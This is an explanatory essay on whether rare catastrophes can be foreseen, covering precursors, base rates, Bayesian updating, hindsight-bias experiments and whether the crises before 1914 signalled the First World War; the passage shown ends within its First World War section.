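# How foreseeable rare catastrophes are, and which trends in AI capability count as warnings

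## Rare catastrophes, precursors and probabilities

A rare catastrophe is a very harmful event of a kind that has happened rarely or never, so nobody can find its frequency just by counting past cases. World wars, the worst pandemics and reactor meltdowns are examples. A catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) would be another, and it has no precedent. Many past catastrophes followed years of visible trouble. For example, a series of diplomatic crises preceded the First World War, and outbreaks of two related coronaviruses preceded Covid-19. Historians, courts and public inquiries ask afterwards whether anyone could have foreseen the disaster from the earlier trouble. Forecasters have to ask in advance whether a disaster can be foreseen, and some now ask this about the steady growth in what AI systems can do.

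Warning signs found after a catastrophe are weak evidence that it was foreseeable, because investigators nearly always find some. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) lists missed signals and dismissed alerts before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Concorde crash, among others. Such signs look obvious partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than people who do not. They also look obvious because investigators who start from an accident rarely count how often the same signs appeared and nothing happened.

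### What "foreseeable" can mean

People who argue over whether a disaster was foreseeable often mean different things by "foreseeable". They may mean that somebody could have imagined that kind of event, that people knew its risk had risen, that somebody could have predicted when it would happen, or that a reasonable person would have acted on the evidence.

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the US government, wrote that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999 the intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration included one among its scenarios, but judged it unlikely because the hijackers would have no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, then dropped the idea, partly because they thought it too unrealistic. Richard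 Clarke, who led counterterrorism policy at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threat warnings. A government with enough analysts will imagine most things at some point, so the fact that one of them imagined an event is very little evidence of how probable it was.

Before Covid-19, people had grounds to think the risk of a coronavirus pandemic was raised. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, concluded that recent experience of SARS and MERS made another coronavirus outbreak at pandemic scale foreseeable. The UK's 2019 risk assessment nevertheless allowed for 820,000 deaths in an influenza pandemic and only 200 from any other new infectious disease, because officials had modelled the latter on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. The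 expert committee behind that scenario had called such an outbreak "likely" and "probable" but declined to estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. People therefore knew about the risk, but too vaguely to predict that a pandemic would begin in early 2020.

Predicting when a catastrophe will happen is much harder, and how hard depends on the type of catastrophe. In 1991, Philippine and American scientists forecast the climax of Mount Pinatubo's eruption in the Philippines early enough for officials to carry out evacuation plans 48 hours before it happened on 15 June. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), this saved more than 5,000 lives. But the USGS says no scientist has ever predicted the date and time, place and magnitude of a major earthquake. Seismologists can only calculate the probability of one in a given area over some number of years.

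Courts have to decide whether a reasonable person should have acted, and Japanese courts reached opposite conclusions about the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011. In 2002 the government had published a long-term earthquake assessment that implied a possible tsunami of more than 15 metres at the plant. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former heads of the plant's operator, TEPCO, to pay 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion, for failing to prepare (Fortune, 2022). The judges held that TEPCO could have finished protective measures in about two years, and noted that other operators had already made rooms watertight (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award and found that the tsunami was not foreseeable (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). Japan's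 Supreme Court had used similar words when it upheld the acquittal of two executives in the criminal case (Newsday).

The two civil courts considered the same assessment and the same wave but disagreed about how firm a warning must be before it obliges a company to build. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the lower court thought the assessment was scientifically reliable and therefore binding on the managers, while the High Court thought the managers should have respected it but that it gave too little basis for starting construction quickly. A wave can therefore be "not foreseeable" in the High Court's sense even if someone worked out its height years before.

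A case can pass one of these tests and fail another. People know that the earthquake risk along an active fault is high. Nobody can predict the day an earthquake will happen, but builders still have good reason to strengthen houses, and the USGS focuses its effort on this kind of protection. Conversely, the fact that somebody once imagined an event does not alone create a duty to act.

### Precursors, indicators and base rates

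The National Academy of Engineering defined precursors broadly, as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. The phrase "lead up to" implies a causal connection, so a precursor is an event or change that comes before a catastrophe and is causally connected to it, as a leaking seal is to an explosion. An indicator is anything observable that a forecaster uses to raise or lower a probability, whether or not it causes anything. For example, a falling barometer is an indicator of a storm but doesn't help cause it. A trend is a change over time in some quantity, such as the number of leaking seals per year. Precursors are usually much more common than accidents, so their trend can show that a system is getting more dangerous before any accident has been recorded.

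Before looking at warning signs, a forecaster needs a base rate, which is how often the event happens in a comparable class of cases. The rate depends on the class chosen. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of an American picked at random at the start of 2000, whose chance of dying that year was about 0.9%. For an American aged 75 or over, it was about 8%. A forecaster can use the narrower class for deaths because there are millions of cases, but for catastrophes that class may contain two cases or none. Much of the disagreement about the probability of catastrophes is about which class to use.

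The hazard of a catastrophe is the probability that it happens in a given period if it has not happened before then. A constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year gives a probability of about 9.5% over a century. A hazard can also change over time, and calling a trend a warning means claiming that the hazard rises with the trend.

A false alarm is a warning sign that isn't followed by a catastrophe. The USGS notes that swarms of small earthquakes and odd animal behaviour are mostly false alarms. Designers of a warning system can reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold for what counts as a sign, but they will then miss some real precursors, particularly those nobody had thought of. The National Academy of Engineering says that in a new or immature technology it may be impossible to specify precisely which precursors should be reported.

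### What one outcome can show

A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of war this year, neither war nor peace will show whether that forecast was right, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But a single outcome can help to compare two forecasters. War is ten times as probable on a forecast of 10% as on a forecast of 1%, so if war comes, it is evidence in favour of the forecaster who said 10%.

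Testing the probabilities themselves requires many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that of 200 things given a 10% chance, about 20 occur. Because a forecaster could achieve this by quoting the base rate every time, *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) pairs calibration with sharpness, which is how tightly a forecast concentrates on particular outcomes. The paper recommends proper scoring rules, which combine the two and give forecasters their best expected score when they state the probabilities they actually believe.

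All of this fails if people look at forecasts only after disasters. Lerch and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that was knowable about each outcome beforehand. Another, the "extremist", took the same forecasts and raised each one by two and a half standard deviations. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that a forecaster who expects scrutiny only after a catastrophe benefits from exaggerating its probability, because nobody will check the years in which nothing happened.

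Probability estimates for rare catastrophes are hard to check against outcomes. If the yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, a century will pass without the event about 90% of the time. If it is 1 in 100, this will still happen about 37% of the time. A hundred uneventful years are therefore only about 2.5 times as likely under the lower probability as under the higher one. In practice, a forecaster's record on questions about more common events has to substitute for a record on catastrophes. This assumes, perhaps reasonably, that skill carries over.

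### How much a sign should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if the catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the catastrophe is not coming. In medical testing, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

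Take an invented catastrophe with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, and a sign that precedes 90% of such catastrophes and appears in 5% of quiet years. The odds before the sign are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.05, which is 18. The odds after the sign are 18 to 999, which makes a probability of 18 in 1,017, or about 1.8%. The same sum is easier to see as a count over 100,000 imaginary years:

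| | Sign appears | No sign | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Quiet year | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All years | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The sign appears in 5,085 years, and catastrophe follows in 90 of them. Seeing the sign should raise the estimated probability of catastrophe about eighteenfold, but 98% of signs are still false alarms. That rate is easy to confuse with the share of quiet years that contain the sign, which is 5%. The 98% figure is so much larger because quiet years outnumber catastrophes 999 to 1.

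A sign can thus be a real warning even when the catastrophe probably won't follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incremental evidence, the amount by which a new fact changes a probability, from total evidence, the level at which the probability ends up, and traces the "base-rate fallacy" to confusing the two. In the example, the incremental evidence is strong, but the probability of a catastrophe remains low enough that the year will probably be quiet. It is a mistake either to announce that the catastrophe is coming or to conclude from the last fifty false alarms that the sign is worthless.

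The right response to a 1.8% probability depends on what is at stake. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a measure would prevent it entirely, the measure is worth up to $1 billion on average in an ordinary year and almost $18 billion in a year with the sign. Cheap precautions easily pass that test. Evacuating a city probably doesn't, because there would be about 55 needless evacuations for each one that saved lives. Hallett argues that governments should give likelihood less weight and plan for unlikely events too. Katharine Hammond, who ran the UK's emergency planning secretariat before the pandemic, told the inquiry that planning for everything that could happen was not reasonable, and that her staff lacked the capacity even for several pandemic scenarios. Her objection has some force, since a country faces a great many risks of 1 in 1,000. But it is a reason to compare those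 risks, not to leave out one that could kill hundreds of thousands.

The result is far more sensitive to the false positive rate than to the share of catastrophes that the sign precedes. If the sign came before every catastrophe instead of 90% of them, the probability of a catastrophe after seeing it would rise only from 1.8% to 2%. If it appeared in 0.5% of quiet years instead of 5%, the probability would be about 15%, and if it appeared in 30% of them, about 0.3%. This is fairly good news for anyone studying rare events, because quiet years are plentiful and researchers can count how many contained the sign. The 90% has to be estimated from a handful of past disasters or, where there have been none, from argument.

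A second sign with the same likelihood ratio would raise the probability from 1.8% to about 24%, provided that the two signs are independent. This means that seeing one makes the other no more likely, both in quiet years and before catastrophes. But signs often share a cause. If ten newspapers repeat the same rumour, counting them as ten signs and multiplying their likelihood ratios would produce near certainty from very little evidence.

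### Black swans and gray rhinos

Two popular labels sort catastrophes by how visible they were beforehand. On his website, Fooled by Randomness, the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb defines a black swan as an event with three properties. It lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people explain it afterwards as though it had been predictable. The policy analyst Michele Wucker coined "gray rhino" for the opposite case, which she defines as "a highly probable, high-impact threat: something we ought to see coming" (Kalb 2016, *Q&A with Michele Wucker*). She stressed that people who see such a threat can choose whether to act (Carnegie Council 2017).

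Once the outcome is known, people can use either label to excuse or accuse. Several witnesses and government departments described Covid-19 to Hallett's inquiry as a black swan, which would have made it nobody's fault. Hallett rejected the description, as has Taleb. People can misuse "gray rhino" in the opposite way, since after any disaster somebody can find the signs and call it obvious. The catastrophe in the worked example fits neither label, because people can conceive of it and watch for a sign of it, but it remains improbable even in the year when the sign appears.

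## Hindsight bias in explaining past catastrophes

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first experiments on hindsight bias for his doctorate in the early 1970s. He wanted to know how much people change their judgement of how probable an outcome was once they learn that it happened, and whether they notice the change. He later recalled in *Hindsight bias* that one of his main influences was Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

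### The Gurkha war and Nixon's travels

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) describes three experiments. In the best known, 100 students in Jerusalem read a 150-word passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but were fighting in their own mountains, while the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. One group of 20 read only this. Four other groups of 20 read the same passage with an added final sentence presenting one of four outcomes as true. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

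| Outcome | Estimate by readers told no outcome | Estimate by readers told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Readers raised their estimates for false outcomes they were told had happened as well as for the true one, so they were not just recognising what had happened. Fischhoff repeated the procedure with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, readers who had been told an outcome gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Only about 2% of them called it certain. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", which fits these results well because most readers still thought things could have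 gone differently.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts readers thought important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for readers who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those given no outcome. An investigator who knows the outcome may therefore pick out different facts from one who doesn't, even before considering probabilities.

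In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. They could barely set it aside, and still rated it 9.2 percentage points more likely, on average, than uninformed students had. In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome guessed how students who did not know it had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. The Gurkha passage was an exception in the second experiment. Students trying to ignore a British victory gave it a 29.8% probability, close to the uninformed students' 29.4%. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error.

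In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Between two weeks and several months after the visits, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall those probabilities, and then to mark which events they believed had happened. For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The proportion was 67% among students asked two weeks after their forecasts and 84% among those asked several months after. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

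The students' original forecasts were fairly well calibrated except for improbable events. They believed that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. When they recalled their forecasts, these surprises almost disappeared, and very few of the events they remembered putting below 30% had happened. Anyone checking a forecasting record from memory would have found little to correct. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of someone who gave an event a 30% chance, remembers giving it 50%, and resolves to be ready next time for anything with a 50% chance. The next 30% event will surprise this person too. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence retells the experiment for intelligence analysts and remarks that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised.

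### What the bias consists of, and how large it is

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), seeing the outcome as inevitable ("It had to happen") and seeing it as foreseeable ("I knew it would happen"). The Nixon study measured misremembering. The Gurkha experiment comes closer to measuring inevitability, because readers rated how likely the war's possible outcomes were, not how well they could have predicted them. People can show one component without another. A minister might remember that she thought war unlikely, yet now believe it was inevitable. She might also believe that it was inevitable but that nobody in her position could have known. Roese and Vohs acknowledge that the experimental evidence for separating the components is still sparse.

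Roese and Vohs trace the sense of inevitability mainly to explanation. An outcome seems more inevitable when a better story connects it to its causes, and a surprising outcome increases the bias only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. This is a particular problem with catastrophes, because public inquiries exist to produce a coherent explanation. Vivid presentation also increases the bias. In one experiment they describe, people who saw a road accident as a computer animation showed more than twice the bias of people who got text and a diagram.

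Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) had people repeatedly estimate an outcome's probability as events unfolded, then reconstruct those estimates once they knew the ending. They remembered the pattern of their growing confidence quite accurately but placed each increase too early. The events lasted less than a minute, so the result may not apply to historians' work. But if the same thing happens over years, a danger that became clear only in the last few weeks will seem to have been clear much earlier.

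On average the bias is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the estimate, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found that estimates were 0.39 standard deviations higher among people who knew the outcome (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). This means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't. The two results nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations.

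Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac-style general-knowledge questions. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A catastrophe is a real event with a bad outcome, so the average effects may overstate the bias in someone who has just learned of one. But Roese and Vohs report that the bias grows with time, and historians often write decades after the event.

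Attempts to repeat the original work have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), in which Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues ran the same experiment on 431 Brazilians, following a preregistered plan, and found no difference between the groups. When they combined all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect was only 0.12. The bias probably does exist, since many studies using other methods have found it. But its size clearly varies a good deal with the material and the readers, so no standard correction for hindsight can be relied on to fix a historian's judgement.

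### Signals, noise and two million cables

Wohlstetter studied the evidence that American officials had before the Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, including decoded Japanese messages. She distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger mass of material that officials received alongside it and that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote in a passage that Fischhoff quotes, but beforehand the same signal has conflicting meanings. Fischhoff credits her with showing how hindsight led people to blame Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander, and President Roosevelt for missing signals obscured by noise.

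She argues that readers underestimate the false positive rate. After an attack, they remember the message that matched it and forget the ones that led nowhere, so they greatly overestimate the likelihood ratio. Researchers who study only cases that ended badly make the same mistake.

The economic historian R. H. Tawney complained that historians make an existing order look inevitable by bringing forward the forces that won and pushing the defeated ones into the background. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001) found that past events seemed less inevitable to experts when they considered particular ways those events could have gone differently. Since the facts had not changed, this is good evidence that expert judgements of inevitability are unstable, though it doesn't show which judgement was nearer the truth. A detailed scenario tends to seem more probable than a vague one, so considering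 specific alternatives can also lead people to underestimate how likely the actual outcome was.

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that people cannot tell at the time which events are historic, because that depends on what happens later. Risi, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Predicting history* (2019), using about two million cables that the US State Department sent and received between 1973 and 1979. They scored how important each cable had seemed at the time, using evidence such as its urgency and secrecy. The evidence also included whether the cable's author had marked it for high-level attention, according to BloombergQuint's *We Are Living in Historic Times. Or Are We?* They compared the scores with a collection of the most important cables, about 0.1% of the total, that historians had compiled decades later. The highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely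 to be in the collection than the lowest-scoring ones (Scientific American).

A difference of four percentage points is large relative to the average cable's 0.1% chance of selection. If historians chose practically none of the lowest-scoring cables, they chose roughly 4% of the highest-scoring ones, about forty times the average rate. On that reading, the diplomats' sense of importance was quite strong evidence, even though historians passed over about 96% of the highest-scoring cables. Risi and colleagues also tried machine-learning models, which found some of the important documents but marked too many others as historic and missed many that historians later chose. They concluded that historical significance is extremely difficult to predict.

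The poor match may also have arisen because the historians knew what had happened after 1979 when they chose their documents. They may have favored cables that suited the later story, much as Fischhoff's readers gave more weight to the sentence about the cautious officers. The other possibility is that the diplomats failed to see what mattered. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and both are probably partly true.

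### When it is rational to change one's mind afterwards

A defender of hindsight can say that people ought to revise their views once they learn how something turned out. The argument runs as follows:

1. Before an event, people are unsure how strong the causes at work are. A reader of the Gurkha passage does not know how badly mountains hamper an army from the plains.
2. Some views about those causes make the eventual outcome more probable than others do.
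3. When the outcome happens, Bayes' rule shifts belief towards the views that made it more probable.
4. If those views are right, the outcome was more probable all along than people had thought.
5. So a rational person's estimate of how probable the outcome was should go up.

This is a sound argument, and Fischhoff and Beyth accept it in principle. They imagine drawing balls from an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and putting each one back. After two reds and two blues, the best estimate of the chance of a blue is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate should rise above 50%. Going simply by the share of blue balls so far, it becomes three in five, or 60%. The general rule for this kind of revision is:

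new estimate = (n × old estimate + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of past cases that would carry as much weight as the old estimate. A single outcome should change an estimate a lot when n is small, because the estimate rests on little knowledge, and hardly at all when n is large.

The students' increases in the table above are about what the rule would produce if their prior knowledge was equivalent to between two and five comparable wars, which seems a fair description of what a student in Jerusalem knew about mountain warfare in Nepal. Fischhoff allowed that the students might have been learning from the outcome, though he doubted it. The Gurkha table alone therefore cannot establish that they were making a mistake, which is how the experiment is usually read.

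The answers in the other experiments are harder to defend this way, because the questions were different. The fifth premise is about how probable the outcome was, given everything known now. In Fischhoff's second experiment, subjects estimated what people would have said without that knowledge, and in the Nixon study, students tried to recall what they had said. A student who has forgotten a forecast can reasonably treat the outcome as a clue to it, since competent forecasters give higher probabilities to things that happen. But sensible guesses of that kind would be too low about as often as too high, whereas three-quarters of the students showed a bias by erring mostly on the high side for events they believed had happened.

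After a rare catastrophe, people can rationally raise their estimate of its probability a lot and still consider it improbable. Suppose they had put the yearly probability of some disaster at 1 in 1,000, based on loose analogies worth about 50 years of experience. After it happens, the rule gives about 2%, twenty times the old figure. If the same estimate had rested on the equivalent of 1,000 years of good records, it would rise only to about 0.2%. In the first case, governments should prepare much more seriously for the next disaster, but the higher estimate doesn't mean that anyone should have expected this one in the year it came.

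Learning and bias can also occur together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* reports an experiment in which Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) asked people to estimate values for several objects, then told them some of the true values. People's memories of their earlier estimates shifted towards the true values, and their estimates for new objects improved. The distorted memory may have been a side effect of useful learning.

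The most direct way to tell a rational revision from a biased one is to give people who do not know the outcome only the evidence that existed beforehand, and ask them for a probability. If they also find the disaster likely, the warning was in the evidence. This is hard to do with famous catastrophes, because everyone knows how they ended, including whoever selects the evidence.

A second check is whether the revised view predicts anything new. *Predicting The Past* (2026) notes that historians often make claims that new documents can test. At least one historian had concluded that the dispute over Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively ended in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt became close. Documents found later showed that the debts kept causing diplomatic tension for decades. An explanation of a catastrophe deserves more trust if it also predicts what unopened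 files contain, or which similar crises stayed peaceful, than if it fits only the original case.

Someone who raises their estimate of the danger of war after a crisis that leads to war should also lower it, if only slightly, after a crisis that doesn't. People who count every disaster as evidence of danger but every escape as luck are not learning from outcomes.

Whether a revision is appropriate also depends on its purpose. Roese and Vohs describe a patient whose early X-ray looked normal and whose later one showed an obvious tumour. The doctor treating the patient today should use the later X-ray, but a court deciding whether the first doctor was negligent should not. Similarly, people should use what they learned from a catastrophe to plan for the next one, but not to judge those who lacked that knowledge at the time.

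### Calling a catastrophe unforeseeable

The opposite error is to say that nobody could have seen a disaster coming when the evidence was good enough to act on. Roese and Vohs explain "I never could have seen it coming" as a way to absolve oneself of blame. Several studies have found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes, and others have found more. Israelis who had supported Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias after his election defeat in 1999 than his opponents did. One proposed explanation for the mixed results is that people who were in charge of a failure tend to claim it was unforeseeable, while bystanders tend to claim they saw it coming.

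If that is right, the two main kinds of witness to a catastrophe are biased in opposite directions. Officials will tell an inquiry that the event was a complete surprise, as several did about Covid-19, and critics who had no part in the decisions will remember the danger as obvious. The inquiry needs documents from before the event that show what people knew, what they thought it meant and which precautions they considered, because it can't find the truth by choosing a midpoint between the two accounts.

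Wohlstetter's argument about noise can also become an excuse, but only if people ignore the end of her book, where she wrote that since no intelligence will provide certainty, "our plans must work without it". A commander who could not have predicted the day and place of an attack might still have been at fault for leaving the fleet unready for one. Fischhoff similarly thought it unfair to condemn people for errors in a system bound to produce some, and self-defeating to do so without admitting the system's weakness and improving it. Officials who say a disaster was unforeseeable are in effect saying that their warning system could not have caught it, so they also have to explain what protection they had in case no warning came.

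### Remedies

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might reduce it. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was, on the whole, no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in studies that didn't.

Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about asking people to explain how other outcomes could have occurred. In a 1988 study, Arkes and colleagues gave physicians a patient's symptoms and the diagnosis that had proved correct. Physicians who first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might be true showed less bias than those who did not, although some bias remained. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for two or three explanations of a different outcome, because people who have to produce ten find it hard, take the difficulty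 as a sign that the outcome was implausible, and end up more biased. They call the method consistently effective, which is a stronger claim than the meta-analysis supports, but an inquiry can easily ask its experts how the disaster might have been avoided by chance.

Expertise offers limited protection against hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task affected the bias, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. After dozens of swings with immediate feedback, experienced baseball players remembered their predictions of where a ball would land better than novices did. Roese and Vohs think that expertise helps only where feedback is this clear and frequent, which it is not for world wars.

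Written forecasts are the surest remedy for misremembering, because people can check them instead of relying on memory. Making a forecast helps only if the record is kept and consulted. Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned students who had made no predictions before Nixon's trips. When these students reconstructed what they would have predicted, their answers were distorted about as much as the memories of students who had made predictions. A useful record includes the date, the probability, and the evidence and reasons behind it, so that a later reader can judge whether the forecaster was careless or unlucky.

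Records of forecasts do less to correct the sense that an outcome was inevitable, since a person can read an old forecast of 10% and decide that the forecaster was a fool. They also cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask. People usually left no stated probabilities for older catastrophes, so historians have to use letters, military plans and prices to infer what they expected. The long dispute over whether the First World War was foreseeable depends largely on such evidence.

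## Whether the crises before 1914 made the First World War foreseeable

Between 1905 and 1913, four crises brought the great powers of Europe close to a general war, but they avoided it each time. Germany and Austria-Hungary were on one side, with France, Russia and, more loosely, Britain on the other. A fifth crisis, in July 1914, led to the First World War.

| Crisis | What it was about | How it ended |
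|---|---|---|
| Morocco, 1905–06 | Germany challenged France's growing control of Morocco | An international conference largely backed France |
| Bosnia, 1908–09 | Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, which Serbia wanted | Russia, Serbia's supporter, gave way to a German demand |
| Agadir, 1911 | Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco as France tightened its hold | Germany accepted French control in return for land in central Africa |
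| Balkan Wars, 1912–13 | Serbia and its neighbours conquered most of the Ottoman Empire's land in Europe | The great powers stayed out, and Serbia gave up its gains on the Adriatic under Austrian pressure |
| July 1914 | Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand | General war |

In June 1914, someone looking back over the first four crises could have concluded either that the danger was growing, because governments came out of each one angrier and better armed, or that diplomats had learned how to stop a quarrel from becoming a general war. Both views had supporters. Mental Floss's *The Balkans for the Balkan Peoples* describes a debate in the Russian parliament before the war, in which a deputy named Markov said that only an agreement with Germany could avert "a most terrible war". The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, replied that French and British support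 had helped bring the crises of 1912 and 1913 to a peaceful end.

The historian Margaret MacMillan writes in *Was World War I Inevitable?* (2014) that many leaders and citizens assumed they would get through the crisis of July 1914 because they had got through the earlier ones. A Berlin newspaper editor asked the German foreign secretary whether he could safely take his family on holiday to Belgium. The foreign secretary told him the crisis would be over by the following week, and the family left on 27 July. In St Petersburg, however, officials and generals were saying that "this time" Russia could not back down.

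### What four escapes can show

Simple arithmetic shows how little the bare record of survival could settle. Suppose that the hazard, meaning here the chance that a crisis would end in general war, followed one of three invented patterns:

| Pattern | Crisis 1 | Crisis 2 | Crisis 3 | Crisis 4 | Chance of surviving all four | Crisis 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 41% | 20% |
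| Doubling | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 41% | 80% |
| Halving | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 41% | 2.5% |

The chance of avoiding war in all four crises is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each one. For the doubling pattern, this is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 0.41. The halving pattern multiplies the same numbers in the opposite order, and the steady pattern gives almost the same result. Avoiding war four times is therefore no evidence for any of these patterns over the others, even though they give very different probabilities of war in the fifth crisis.

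A forecaster who began by thinking the three patterns equally likely would still think so in June 1914. Averaging the chances they imply gives a 34% chance of war in the next crisis. A forecaster with no theory about patterns might use a rule from the mathematician Laplace, which adds to the record one imaginary crisis that led to war and one that did not. That gives one war in six crises, or 17%. Serious crises had come a little less than once every two years, so the two figures imply a roughly 7% to 15% risk of general war each year. At that risk, the coming year would probably be peaceful, but a prudent government would prepare for war.

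The outbreak of war does distinguish the patterns. It was 4 times as probable on the doubling pattern as on the steady one, and 32 times as probable as on the halving one. Someone who had thought all three equally likely should now give the doubling pattern a probability of 78%. Historians writing after 1914 are therefore right to think it more likely that the danger had been growing, but they know that war broke out, which nobody could have known in June.

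People before the war also had evidence from how each crisis had ended. For example, the loser of the last crisis might vow never to yield again, with a 60% chance of this on the doubling pattern, 30% on the steady one and 10% on the halving one. Such a vow would raise the estimate for the fifth crisis from 34% to 54%. But it is hard to find out how well such behaviour distinguishes dangerous series of crises from harmless ones.

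### The case that the danger was mounting

Political scientists have studied whether repeated crises between the same states become more dangerous. In *When Will They Ever Learn?* (1983), Russell Leng found that evenly matched states tended to bargain more coercively from one crisis to the next, particularly after a bad outcome. Michael Colaresi and William Thompson, in *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?* (2002), found that crises between rivals are connected and that the risk of escalation grows as crises accumulate.

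The explanation is that governments take a harder line after a crisis. The government that backed down decides that it was too soft, so it arms and promises its allies and public that it will stand firm, while the one that won decides that threats work. In the next crisis, each expects the other to yield and is less willing to yield itself.

Events before 1914 fit this account fairly well. Russia backed down over Bosnia in 1909 and talked of its credibility in 1914. Austria-Hungary got its way by threatening Serbia in 1913, and threatened it again the following summer. German generals feared that Russia's growing army would be too strong to fight by 1917. According to MacMillan, this fear made them think that if a war had to come, this was the time, though it did not make them deliberately bring one about. Mental Floss reports that in February 1914 the *Berliner Post* openly argued for attacking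 while France was unready and Russia feared revolution.

Diplomats had managed four crises well before July 1914, and relying on that success may also have made the fifth more dangerous. Mulligan (2019), in *When political leaders choose catastrophe*, points out that most of the key diplomats of July 1914 had recently settled the disputes over Morocco and the Balkans. They had the skills to avoid a war and expected one to be catastrophic. But Kurt Riezler, an adviser to the German chancellor, had argued that in any crisis the powers with less at stake would back down rather than risk a European war. Each crisis that ended peacefully seemed to confirm this. The reasoning fails when both sides believe their vital interests are at risk, as Mulligan thinks they did in 1914, when leaders saw retreat as a catastrophe too.

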